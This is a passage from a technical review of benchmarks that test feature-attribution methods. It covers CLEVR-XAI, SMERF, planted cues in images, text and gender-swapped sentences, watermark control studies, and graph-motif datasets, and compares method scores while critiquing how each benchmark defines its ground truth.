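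A simple question has two masks, one for the target object and one for all objects in the scene. Complex questions have no single correct set of relevant objects, so they have four masks. In one example, the program selects the shiny objects, finds the only sphere among them and then looks for other objects of the same size. The masks contain:

- the sphere, because the program had to single it out
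- the sphere and the three objects that match its size
- every object that any step returned, which adds a large shiny cylinder
- all objects in the scene.

Even the third mask may be too small, because a network has to check the size of every object, including those it rules out, to find the ones that match the sphere. The mask of all objects covers the rejected objects too, but it is the same for every question, so it cannot show whether an attribution depends on the question.

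Arras and colleagues trained a Relation Network, which pairs locations in the image and processes each pair together with the question. It correctly answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones, but only 72.2% of one type of counting question. The scores below cover only correctly answered questions, and those for complex questions exclude counting. Each pair of scores gives the mean mass accuracy, then the mean rank accuracy.

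| Method | Simple, target object | Simple, all objects | Complex, singled-out objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 / 0.72 | 0.96 / 0.74 | 0.82 / 0.64 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 / 0.69 | 0.90 / 0.76 | 0.78 / 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.97 / 0.72 | 0.67 / 0.49 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.34 | 0.49 / 0.33 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 / 0.53 | 0.72 / 0.48 | 0.65 / 0.50 |
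| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.73 / 0.49 | 0.64 / 0.50 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 / 0.46 | 0.72 / 0.29 | 0.48 / 0.31 |
| Gradient | 0.49 / 0.34 | 0.66 / 0.36 | 0.45 / 0.28 |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 / 0.31 | 0.56 / 0.33 | 0.39 / 0.25 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 / 0.21 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.17 / 0.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 / 0.17 | 0.32 / 0.39 | 0.15 / 0.22 |
| Chance | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.05 / 0.05 |

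Excitation Backprop is a version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions. Guided Backprop and Deconvnet are variants of the gradient that discard negative values during the backward pass. VarGrad measures how much the gradient varies between noisy copies of the input. The chance row gives the average share of the image that each mask covers.

A map that highlighted every object equally and ignored the question would be a stricter baseline than chance. The target object covers about 16% of the total object area, so this map would have a mass accuracy of about 0.16. Deconvnet scores only slightly higher, and Grad-CAM scores lower. Grad-CAM's map has 7 × 7 cells in this network, and one cell covers more of the image than a typical small object. Arras and colleagues also attribute its low score to the way it averages the gradient over all positions, which dilutes the information.

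### How the mask and the settings change the ranking

Integrated gradients ranks third in mass accuracy when the mask covers only the target object, well behind LRP, but first when the mask covers every object. It puts about a quarter of its attribution on objects other than the target. The masks don't show whether this is an error by the method or whether the network uses those objects, which it may do because a Relation Network is built to compare parts of a scene.

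The choice of baseline probably accounts for much of the 0.97. Arras and colleagues tried three baselines for integrated gradients and kept the best, a uniform image in the dataset's average colour. That colour is close to the grey of the floor, so floor pixels get almost no attribution, whatever the network does. With a black baseline, the mass accuracy on the target object was only 0.27. SmoothGrad's score would also have been at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommend. Arras and colleagues tuned every method's settings on the simple questions, using the target-object mask, so these are best-case scores.

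Mass accuracy also depends on object size. For target objects of more than 1,000 pixels, the gradient's score rises from 0.49 to 0.82 and LRP's from 0.85 to 0.91. LRP's lead shrinks from 0.36 to 0.09, so it depends heavily on how many small objects the scenes contain.

To test whether the target object is the right ground truth, Arras and colleagues scored questions about colour separately, because a network can determine an object's colour only from the object itself. The scores hardly changed, with LRP at 0.87 instead of 0.85, so they concluded that the network relies mainly on the target whatever the question. This reasoning is partly circular, because it uses attributions to justify the mask used to score them. A more direct test would be to remove or recolour the other objects and check whether the answer changes.

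The ranking also contradicts earlier work. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attributions change when a network's weights or training labels are randomised. Grad-CAM passed and Guided Backprop failed, but here Guided Backprop ranks above Grad-CAM. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomisation tests are too far removed from the prediction being explained. However, Arras and colleagues' benchmark tests only where the attribution falls, and a method can highlight the right object without showing how the network uses it.

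### Later runs on the same scenes

The 2022 ranking covers one network with one set of tuned methods, and later experiments suggest it may not hold for others. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022) returned to the Relation Network and tested LRP and Excitation Backprop before and after changing its structure. They merged its batch normalisation layers, which rescale values by fixed amounts after training, into neighbouring layers without changing the function the network computes.

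On complex questions, with a mask of every object that any step returned, LRP's rank accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.63 and Excitation Backprop's fell from 0.66 to 0.62. This reversed the order of the two methods, although the network's answers stayed the same. Such a change does not affect methods that depend only on the function the network computes, such as the gradient and integrated gradients. Arras and colleagues had also tried merging these layers for LRP and found no improvement, so the effect seems to depend on other settings.

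Katakam (2026), in *AGOP as Explanation*, used the scenes for a different task, in which a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, classified each scene by whether most of its objects were metal or rubber. Katakam kept only scenes in which at least 60% of the objects shared a material, and the network reached 91.5% accuracy. The ground truth was a mask of all the objects, because a mask of a single object would penalise a method for highlighting the others that count towards the answer.

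Every method scored close to chance. Integrated gradients had a mass accuracy of 0.151, while random values scored 0.154. In the original study, integrated gradients scored 0.97 with the same type of mask. SmoothGrad scored highest, at 0.169. Katakam used a black baseline, which had also worked badly for Arras and colleagues, but this cannot explain why the plain gradient, which has no baseline, fell from 0.66 to 0.162. Part of that fall may come from the squaring that Arras and colleagues used when they combined the colour channels. The network, the task and the image size also differed.

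Katakam's own method, AGOP-Weighted, multiplies the gradient at each pixel by that pixel's typical gradient in the training data. Katakam reports that AGOP-Weighted had an IoU of 0.129, 18% higher than the 0.109 for integrated gradients. Random values scored 0.130, so AGOP-Weighted did no better than chance.

### SMERF: rules that grow more complex

CLEVR-XAI's designers had to infer which objects the network uses. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) designed SMERF to check this by changing one object at a time. Their motivating example is a network that recognises a baseball bat from the hitter and the glove instead of the bat itself. In the simplified version, a 64 × 64 black image can contain a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 × 10 pixels and a small box of 4 × 4 pixels, all white and in random positions. There are 12 possible combinations, counting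 images without a letter. They define seven rules for labelling the images and train a separate network on each rule.

| Setting | Rule |
|---|---|
| Simple 1 | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Simple 2 | 0 for the letter A, 1 for B |
| Complex 1 | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 |
| Complex 2 | With the small box, 1 if the large box is also present. Without it, the letter decides. |
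| Complex 3 | With the large box, 1 if the small box is also present. Without it, the letter decides. |
| Complex 4 | With the small box, the letter decides. Without it, 1 if the large box is present. |
| Complex 5 | With the large box, the letter decides. Without it, 1 if the small box is present. |

Each rule uses only the combinations for which it defines a label. Kim and colleagues tested each trained network separately on new images of every such combination. Accuracy was 100% for most combinations and never below 90%. This is much stronger evidence than a high overall accuracy, because a network that had learned to use the letter instead of the large box would fail on every combination in which the two indicate different labels. The check shows which objects determine the label, but not which pixels of an object the network needs.

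Kim and colleagues then computed mass accuracy separately for the relevant and irrelevant objects. They called an attribution successful if more than half of it was on the relevant objects. Under the simple rules, all of the 15 methods and variants succeeded on average except the gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backprop. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded on every combination they examined for both simple rules.

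Every method scored lower under the complex rules. Integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, which had done well before, barely averaged one half, and the scores of Grad-CAM and a version of SHAP for deep networks dropped more. The only method to succeed on every combination for a complex rule was a variant of LRP, on the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated gradients highlighted essentially every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule a network had learned.

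The complex rules needed a larger network, which could have affected the comparison, but scores also fell when Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with two standard architectures, AlexNet and VGG16. Clutter also lowered scores, and even under a simple rule, adding an irrelevant object drew attribution away from the relevant one. When photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background, every method scored far below the threshold on its worst combination, even for the simple rules.

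Some of the fall may come from the masks. Under the rule Complex 2, an image with the small box and the letter A but no large box has the label 0, and its mask marks the small box as the only relevant object. Removing the small box leaves the label at 0, because the label then depends on the letter, and A gives 0. Removing the letter or changing it to B also leaves the label at 0. The only change to a single object that produces a 1 is adding the large box. A method that correctly found that the small box made no difference to this label would lose points.

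### Shapes on cluttered pages

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a *Where's Waldo?* dataset of cluttered scenes, each with only one relevant object. The object is a circle, square or triangle, either filled or empty, which gives six classes. Its colour, size, angle and position are random. All six classes use the same set of background pages, and the test pages do not appear in training. Four networks of different designs reached about 99% accuracy. Domeniconi and colleagues infer that the networks decide by the shape and that the evidence therefore matches the shape's mask.

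This inference assumes that the background does not identify the class and that the network does not use it. The first claim follows from the design, but the second may be false. A network may use pixels near the shape to separate it from the clutter, much as the models in the suppressor benchmarks used noise pixels, so attribution to the background is not always an error about the model. Empty shapes are a particular problem because the background visible inside an empty square distinguishes it from a filled one, yet a mask of the outline alone would count that area as irrelevant.

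The second claim, that the network uses the whole shape, does not follow from the accuracy. The scoring makes this matter, because Domeniconi and colleagues compare each attribution with the mask by cosine similarity:

similarity = Σaᵢgᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σgᵢ²)

where gᵢ is again 1 inside the mask and 0 outside. Suppose a network recognises squares from one corner that covers a tenth of the mask. An attribution spread evenly over that corner describes the network perfectly but has a similarity of only √0.1, or 0.32. An attribution that covers the whole square and an equal area of background has a similarity of 1/√2, or 0.71. Mass accuracy would reverse the order, with 1 for the corner and 0.5 for the larger region.

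The dataset's main purpose was to compare measures that need no ground truth. Domeniconi and colleagues recommend ARCC, a new measure that combines a pixel-removal test called ROAD with measures of an attribution's stability and compactness. ARCC had the highest correlation with cosine similarity on the shapes. On FunnyBirds, where the ground truth comes from removing parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well. ARCC's advantage over ROAD may therefore depend partly on the assumption that networks use whole shapes.

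### When part of an object is enough

Other experiments give good reason to doubt that assumption. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* reports tests on silhouettes that networks had classified correctly. The networks did nearly as well when researchers rearranged the silhouettes but kept the curvature of short stretches of the edge, but performance collapsed when researchers kept the overall shape and made the edge jagged. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later paper from the same group, reports that networks classified images by texture when it conflicted with shape, as in a picture of a teapot with the surface of a golf ball. A network trained only on plain shapes has no such textures to learn from, but it can still rely on short pieces of edge.

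Sometimes the evidence a classifier uses is not a recognisable part of an object. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) found that a classifier can make the same prediction from a very sparse subset of an image's unaltered pixels as from the whole image. In ImageNet, those pixels were often at the image's border.

CLEVR-XAI is also open to this problem, because a small patch is enough to identify the colour of a cube. Mass accuracy does not penalise an attribution for highlighting only that patch, but rank accuracy selects as many of the highest-ranked pixels as the mask contains. If a network uses a fifth of the object and the attribution gives all other pixels random noise, the rest of the selected pixels come from all over the image, and the score is only slightly above 0.2. This may be one reason why LRP has a mass accuracy of 0.91 on large objects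 but a rank accuracy of 0.73.

### When the evidence is an absence

A mask can also fail because the answer depends on something missing from the image. If there is no red cube, the answer to "Is there a red cube?" is no, and there is nothing to mark. Arras and colleagues excluded such questions from their scores. Kim and colleagues likewise computed no score for relevant objects when none were present. In the conditional rules, however, they still scored images whose label depended on a missing box, using only the objects that were present.

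In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to distinguish images with a green pixel from images without one. Images in both classes also contained 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, so only the green pixel distinguished the classes. In the trained network, red and blue pixels raised the output for "no green pixel" and a green pixel lowered it. For an image without green, integrated gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels. These pixels do raise the output, but they are equally common in both classes, so the map does not show why the network classified the image as having no green pixel.

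The absence of a feature also matters in larger networks. Hesse and colleagues studied channels in the last layers of networks trained on ImageNet. They found the 100 images that activated each channel most and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In a ResNet-50, a random patch lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, while a patch chosen because it suppressed the channel lowered it to 0.03. The effect was also large in an older convolutional network but much weaker in a vision transformer. In several examples, features of one dog breed suppressed a channel that responded to a similar breed.

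Hesse and colleagues showed the practical risk using photographs of skin lesions. They added a coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They then trained the network to give the patch little attribution when it predicted "benign", a standard way to stop a network from using a misleading clue. When they tested it on malignant images with a patch, it classified only 17% correctly. It had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy, which the attributions for "benign" did not show.

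Their remedy is to compute the attribution for a class on images from other classes. In the toy task, they explained the output for "no green pixel" on an image that did contain one, and the green pixel received a negative score. When they added the same step to training, accuracy on malignant images with a patch rose to 43%. SMERF could test its missing boxes similarly, by explaining the output for label 0 on images that contain the large box and checking whether the box gets a negative score.

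## Cues planted in real images and text

Rendered scenes are much simpler than the photographs and texts that people usually want explained. A half-synthetic benchmark starts from real inputs and alters them so that a known cue predicts the label. The cue can be a watermark, a pasted object or an invented word, and the designer knows exactly where it is. Hesse and colleagues, for example, added coloured patches to photographs of skin lesions.

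The rest of the input stays real, so nobody knows what else in it might predict the label. The designer therefore has to show that the model learned the planted cue and did not solve the task some other way.

### Relabelling the data

*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* describes a way to prove that a model relies on a planted cue. Zhou and colleagues first reassign the labels so that the original content predicts them poorly or not at all, then alter each input according to its new label.

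If a coin flip decides the new label of each photograph in a dataset of two bird species, nothing in a photograph predicts its label, and no model's expected accuracy on new photographs can exceed 50%. If a watermark is then added to every photograph labelled 1, a model that classifies 95% of new photographs correctly must be using the watermark.

The relabelling can also be partial. If the new label matches the species 70% of the time, a model that ignores the watermark can reach at most 70% accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy must disagree with every such model on at least 20% of the photographs, because its accuracy is at least 20 points higher. The more accurate model may also use the bird, so attribution to the bird is not necessarily an error.

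For a photograph with the label 0, the cue is the missing watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore define the relevant region as everything that any of the alterations could have changed, and call it the joint effective region. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates why this matters with a model that learned to recognise sheep by a patch planted on the training images, and then often classified sheep without the patch as cows. In one such error, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, so its map did not reveal the patch's role.

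Zhou and colleagues tested saliency maps, which are attributions for the pixels of an image; attention weights, which a text model uses to combine information from different words; and rationales, which are words that one part of a model selects and another part uses to predict the label. They found several deficiencies and recommend testing new methods against a known answer before anyone relies on them. On images, the attribution methods did not work well for cues that are hard to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, found the same weakness with a blurred background.

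A high attention weight does not show which word supplied the cue, because after a few layers the information at one word's position includes information from other words. With rationales, the predictor sees only the selected words, but the selector reads the whole text and could signal the label through its choice, for example by picking "the" for one label and "a" for the other. High accuracy would then show that the model as a whole uses the cue, even though the rationale leaves it out.

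### Objects pasted on scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) compares pairs of models instead. Its benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images, each with one of ten kinds of object pasted at a random place on one of ten kinds of scene. Every object appears equally often in every kind of scene, so neither predicts the other. Yang and Kim trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, then tested both with parts of the images removed.

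| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, chance accuracy is 10%, so each network depends on the part it was meant to use. Yang and Kim claim only that an object matters much more to the object network than to the scene network, not that they know its exact importance to either. A good method should therefore give the object more attribution in the object network. Their main score is the average attribution of the object's pixels in the object network minus the average in the scene network.

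Grad-CAM had the largest difference among the methods that score pixels. Guided Backprop barely changed between models and always outlined the object. CLEVR-XAI instead ranked Guided Backprop above Grad-CAM. Object size is probably one reason, because BAM's objects measure a third to a half of the scene, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse maps. The benchmarks also measure different things, since CLEVR-XAI scores where the attribution falls for one network and BAM scores how much the attribution changes between networks.

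Yang and Kim also tried to vary importance by degrees. They trained ten scene networks, the first with a dog in every image of one scene class, the second with dogs in two classes, and so on up to all ten. A dog identifies bamboo forests if it appears only in them, but it becomes less informative as more classes contain it. They then removed the dog from test images of bamboo forests. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 percentage points for the networks with dogs in one to six classes, with no steady trend, and changed by at most 2 points for the rest, so the dog's importance had roughly two levels instead of ten. Grad-CAM's attributions followed the drop in accuracy more closely than those of the other pixel methods, but this test cannot show whether Grad-CAM measures smaller differences in importance.

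Another of Yang and Kim's tests needs only one network. They add a dog-like pattern to a scene and adjust it until the network's outputs are almost unchanged. Except for Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, most methods gave that region much more attribution in over 80% of the images. Yang and Kim count this as a false alarm, but the network may still be responding to the pattern. Some parts of it may raise an output while others lower it by the same amount, and Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions, which leaves out the parts that lower it.

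### Planted words

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, plant cues in text. They used short film reviews (SST2), long film reviews (IMDB) and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or harmless. The cues consist of invented tokens, the units into which a model divides text, and come in three types:

- **Single token.** There is one invented token for each label, and its presence decides the label.
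- **Token in context.** The same tokens decide the label only if another invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both tokens are present, and the one that comes first decides the label.

Each altered example is a copy of a text, given a randomly chosen label and the matching cue. These copies make the training set 20% larger. Some of the tokens from the two-token cues are also inserted into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that a single token is not enough to reveal an altered text.

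They then train one model on the mixed data and another on the original data. On new texts in which the cue decides the label, the models trained on mixed data were always at least 99.7% accurate, while those trained on original data were 50% accurate. As in the coin-flip example, only the cue could have produced the high accuracy. On ordinary texts, the planted cues lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

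Their main score is the fraction of the cue's tokens that appear among the k top-ranked tokens, where k is the number of tokens in the cue. The table shows results on the short film reviews for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words in order, and for BERT, a pretrained language model. Each cell gives the scores for a single token, a token in context and an ordered pair.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
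|---|---|---|
| Gradient, by length | 0.95 / 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Input times gradient | 1.00 / 0.76 / 0.92 | 0.29 / 0.58 / 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 / 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.58 / 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 / 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.88 / 0.77 |

The best method for BERT is among the worst for the LSTM. A method's success on single-token cues is also a poor guide to its success on two-token cues. On long film reviews, input times gradient found every single-token cue in the LSTM but scored only 0.35 on tokens in context, which are two-token cues. A score near 0.50 on a two-token cue often means that the method ranks one token at the top and misses the other. On the toxicity data, someone using the LSTM's gradient would have had to read an average of about 26 tokens down the ranking to find both parts of a token in context.

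Small technical choices had large effects. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a token is also a list, which the user has to reduce to one score. Treating that list as a vector and taking its length worked almost perfectly for BERT, but taking the mean of its entries gave scores between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline mattered most. When the planted cue was a single token in a long review, the method scored 0.99 on BERT with the mask token as the baseline and 0.28 with the padding token.

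A positive review may receive a cue that also means "positive", which gives the model two reasons for its answer. Bastings and colleagues repeated the test with cues that always contradicted the original label and got very similar results. However, for the models trained on original data, they checked only accuracy and did not compare attributions with those of the other models. A method that tends to highlight unusual tokens in any model could therefore score well.

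### Sentences that differ only in gender

*GECOBench* (Wilming, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary words as cues rather than invented tokens, which stand out in a sentence. It takes 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and creates a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. The model has to identify which version it is given. One dataset changes every gendered word, so "She touches the heart of her aunt" becomes "He touches the heart of his uncle". A second dataset changes only words that refer to the subject, so "aunt" stays in all three versions. The changed words are the ground truth, and the score is mass accuracy.

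The researchers adapted BERT to the task in several ways, from training only its last layer to adjusting nearly the whole model. On the dataset with every gendered word changed, these models classified 98.7% to 99.8% of sentences correctly. Integrated gradients scored highest of the attribution methods for every BERT model. When only the subject's words changed, most methods scored below 0.25.

No attribution method for BERT did as well as a simple comparison method based on each word's covariance with the label across the dataset. This method ignores the model and gives a word the same score in every sentence. It did better mostly because the ground truth is based on the data, as the activation pattern did in the suppressor benchmarks.

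Wilming and colleagues attribute BERT's low scores partly to gender bias from its original training. For example, BERT may associate "kitchen" with women, although the word appears equally often in all three versions. As evidence, they note that scores rose when they retrained or adjusted BERT's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. Almost every method also scored much higher on a small model trained only on the new sentences.

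Neither comparison isolates the effect of bias. The small model differs from BERT in size and structure as well as in its training. On the dataset with every gendered word changed, the BERT model with adjusted embeddings and attention layers scored lower than the models in which only the embeddings and the last layer had changed. If more retraining only removed more bias, that model should have scored at least as high. If BERT does use "kitchen", a method loses points for correctly highlighting that word.

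### Watermarks on cats and dogs

In one of the best-known successes of feature attribution, Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP in 2019 on a model that classified photographs of horses, and the heatmap highlighted a photographer's watermark. The watermark appeared mostly on horse pictures, so many readers concluded that LRP had revealed that the model learned it. *Feature salience*, by Benedict Clark and colleagues from the group behind the suppressor benchmarks, tests whether the heatmap would have looked different if the model had not learned the watermark.

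Clark and colleagues collected 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. The watermark is a pale, translucent logo with a line of text near the top of the image. They trained networks under three conditions:

- In the confounded condition, the watermark is on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it is a clue to the label.
- In the balanced condition, it is on half of the images in each class, so it says nothing about the label.
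- In the third condition, there are no watermarks.

They used the same type of convolutional network throughout and trained 25 per condition, with five random starts for each of five data splits. The table shows the networks' AUROC for separating cats from dogs.

| Training | Confounded test | Balanced test | No watermarks in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
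| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The labels are still the real ones, so there is no known ceiling like the one in Zhou and colleagues' procedure. The evidence that the confounded networks learned the watermark is that their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped being informative, while the balanced networks showed no such drop.

The researchers then gave every network the same test images twice, once with the watermark and once without. They computed attributions with Deconvnet, integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients) and two versions of LRP. A Laplace edge filter and the image itself served as trivial comparators. Their measure is the relative importance of the watermark:

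RIW = (average |aᵢ| over watermark pixels) / (average |aᵢ| over all pixels)

A value of 1 means the watermark gets no more than its share. These averages are for cat images, and the results for dogs were similar but mostly a little lower.

| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermarks in training | Confounded, unmarked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.11 |
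| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.10 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 1.01 |
| Laplace filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |

The watermark covers 12% of the image. With integrated gradients, it received 23% of the attribution in networks that had learned it as a clue, 21% in networks that had learned it was uninformative, and 30% in networks that had never seen a watermark.

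Across all three training conditions, the presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variance in RIW, depending on the method. The difference between confounded and balanced training explained 2% or 3%. This effect was statistically reliable and always in the expected direction, but far too small to see in a single heatmap. When networks that never saw a watermark in training were included, training explained 8% to 31%, because those networks gave the watermark the most attribution, even more than networks for which it was informative. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from image to image.

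Scoring only the confounded networks would have suggested that all five methods found the clue. But the methods produced nearly the same highlight for the balanced networks, where the clue was worthless. Without a control model that never learned to rely on the cue, a highlight on a planted cue is therefore weak evidence that a model uses it. Likewise, the model may well have used the photographer's mark in the horse photographs, but a model that did not could have produced a similar heatmap.

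### Brighter and darker images

Clark and colleagues ran a second study using lightness as the cue, because it affects the whole image, whereas a watermark occupies only one part. They used 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, and represented each pixel by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded condition, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the balanced condition, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. The remaining images, and all those in the baseline condition, had a standard spread of lightness.

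The confounded networks relied on the cue more heavily than in the watermark study. Their AUROC fell from 0.97 on confounded images to 0.64 on balanced ones. The balanced and baseline networks scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on all three test sets.

The researchers measured the attribution to lightness relative to the average of the three channels. For every method except Deconvnet, this value rose when they brightened an image and fell when they darkened it, regardless of how they had trained the network. In the confounded condition, darkening was just as informative as brightening, so a method that detected informative features should have given lightness more attribution in both cases. Deconvnet gave it slightly more in both cases for the confounded networks and showed no noticeable difference for the other networks.

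### Objections to the watermark study

For three of the five methods, much of the effect probably comes from the baseline. Integrated gradients and Gradient SHAP compared each image with black, which favors a pale watermark. To test the role of pixel values, Clark and colleagues reversed the scale so that 0 was the brightest value and 1 the darkest, then trained new networks. The pictures were the same and the networks performed equally well, but for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the region's share of attribution in all three conditions. For integrated gradients, it lowered the share in two conditions and made no visible difference in the third. Only Deconvnet and LRP-αβ still gave the region more attribution when it had a watermark, as the edge filter did.

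The paper's title attributes the misleading highlights to salience, meaning how much a feature stands out visually. That explanation fits Deconvnet and LRP-αβ better than the other three methods, whose results depended on how the image was coded as numbers. The lightness study has the same ambiguity, because a darker image also has lightness values closer to zero. The heatmaps are misleading under either explanation, since black is a common baseline and a user would see the same highlight. A possible remedy is to use the same image without the watermark as the baseline. Integrated gradients would then give the unaltered pixels scores of zero, and its scores on the watermark would add up to the change in output that the watermark caused. That total would be close to zero for a network that ignored the watermark. However, users with real data seldom have an unmarked copy.

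Absolute values may also hide a difference between the networks. In a confounded network, the watermark should count consistently towards "dog". In a balanced network, some of its pixels may raise the output and others lower it, with little overall effect. If half the pixels score 1 and half score −1, the signed total is zero, but the absolute total is the same as if they all scored 1. Clark and colleagues took absolute values to measure importance for either class, so their results do not rule out that signed attributions would separate the networks better.

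They also used every method's default settings. Tuning might have improved the results, as it did on CLEVR-XAI, but the defaults are the fairer test for users who have no known answer to tune against. All the results come from one fairly small convolutional design, so testing a broader range of networks would be useful.

The most serious question is whether the control networks ignore the watermark, and those trained without watermarks clearly do not. Their AUROC fell from 0.90 on unmarked images to 0.87 on the balanced test and 0.85 on the confounded one. Most of the marks in the confounded test are on dogs, so the lower score there suggests that the mark tended to push images towards "cat", although the results varied considerably between networks. A high attribution to the mark may therefore be faithful to these networks, even though they never learned it as a clue.

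The balanced networks are better controls. Their AUROC stayed at 0.89 on all three tests, so the watermark did not push their outputs consistently towards either class. It could still have changed individual outputs in both directions. These networks may also use the watermark as a suppressor variable, subtracting it to recover the fur underneath. Clark and colleagues had each test image with and without the watermark, but they report only the AUROC for whole test sets. The change in output for each pair could help show whether the networks used the watermark. If RIW followed that change, the attributions would be tracking the model after all.

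### Testing the control models

Adebayo and colleagues build a check of this kind into their experiments. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a background blur in images for three tasks, two with X-rays and one with dog breeds. To test a model, they took images it did not assign to the cue's class, added the cue and counted how many switched to that class. A model counts as reliant on the cue if more than 85% switch, and as normal only if fewer than 10% switch for every cue and every class. The 10% limit rules out large effects on the control model's decisions, but smaller changes in its outputs could still pass.

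Adebayo and colleagues next compared the heatmaps of normal and reliant models on the same images with the cue. If the heatmaps are similar, a user could wrongly conclude that a normal model relies on the cue. They found that attribution methods are prone to this error, as the watermark study had, even though their own controls had passed a stricter test.

The result depends partly on how they measured similarity. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, applied the same measure, SSIM, to artificial heatmaps. For a model that relied on a stripe, the heatmap marked only the stripe, and for a normal model it marked only the object. These ideal heatmaps should score as very different, but their similarity was 0.990 out of 1. Random heatmaps scored 0.996. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the two groups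 probably scaled their maps differently, but a high SSIM value is still hard to interpret by itself.

Cardozo and colleagues propose training a classifier to tell from a heatmap whether the model that produced it relied on a particular cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each for testing. On simple images of shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The heatmaps therefore contained information about what the models had learned, although Cardozo and colleagues add that people often cannot see it.

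This is compatible with the watermark study. Cardozo and colleagues made their models rely on the cue as strongly as possible, while the watermark was only an 80/20 clue that competed with the animals. Their classifier also used the whole heatmap, whereas RIW reduces it to one number and discards the signs. But training the classifier required heatmaps from many models already known to rely on the cue or not, which a user with a single model and no control doesn't have.

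## Graphs with an inserted motif

A planted cue can also be a pattern of connections in a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network (GNN) starts with a list of numbers for each node. Each layer combines a node's numbers with those of its neighbours, so after three layers a node's numbers can carry information from up to three steps away. The network then classifies single nodes, or pools the numbers of all the nodes to classify the whole graph. Attributions for GNNs usually score nodes or edges.

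### Houses and rings

Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, traces the standard test to GNNExplainer, the first method designed specifically for GNNs, which Rex Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019. GNNExplainer gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to find a small set of edges that preserves the prediction. To test it, Ying and colleagues generated random graphs and attached small patterns, called motifs, that determine the labels. Three datasets of this kind are still in wide use:

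- BA-Shapes has a random base graph of 300 nodes and 80 "houses". A house is a square with a triangular roof, with five nodes and six edges. Some random extra edges add noise. The GNN has to classify each node as the top, shoulder or bottom of a house, or as part of the base.
- Tree-Cycles attaches 80 six-node rings to a branching tree, and the GNN has to tell ring nodes from tree nodes.
- BA-2Motifs, a later addition, consists of many small graphs. Each contains either a house or a five-node ring, and the GNN classifies the whole graph.

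The edges of the motif are the ground truth, which is therefore data-based.

### What can go wrong

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, list several ways in which this comparison can mislead.

Redundant evidence can make the score misleading. Suppose a graph belongs to class 1 if it contains a house motif, and one graph contains two. Either house is enough for the GNN to identify the class. If the ground truth marks only one of them, a method that highlights the other scores zero, even if the GNN relied on that house.

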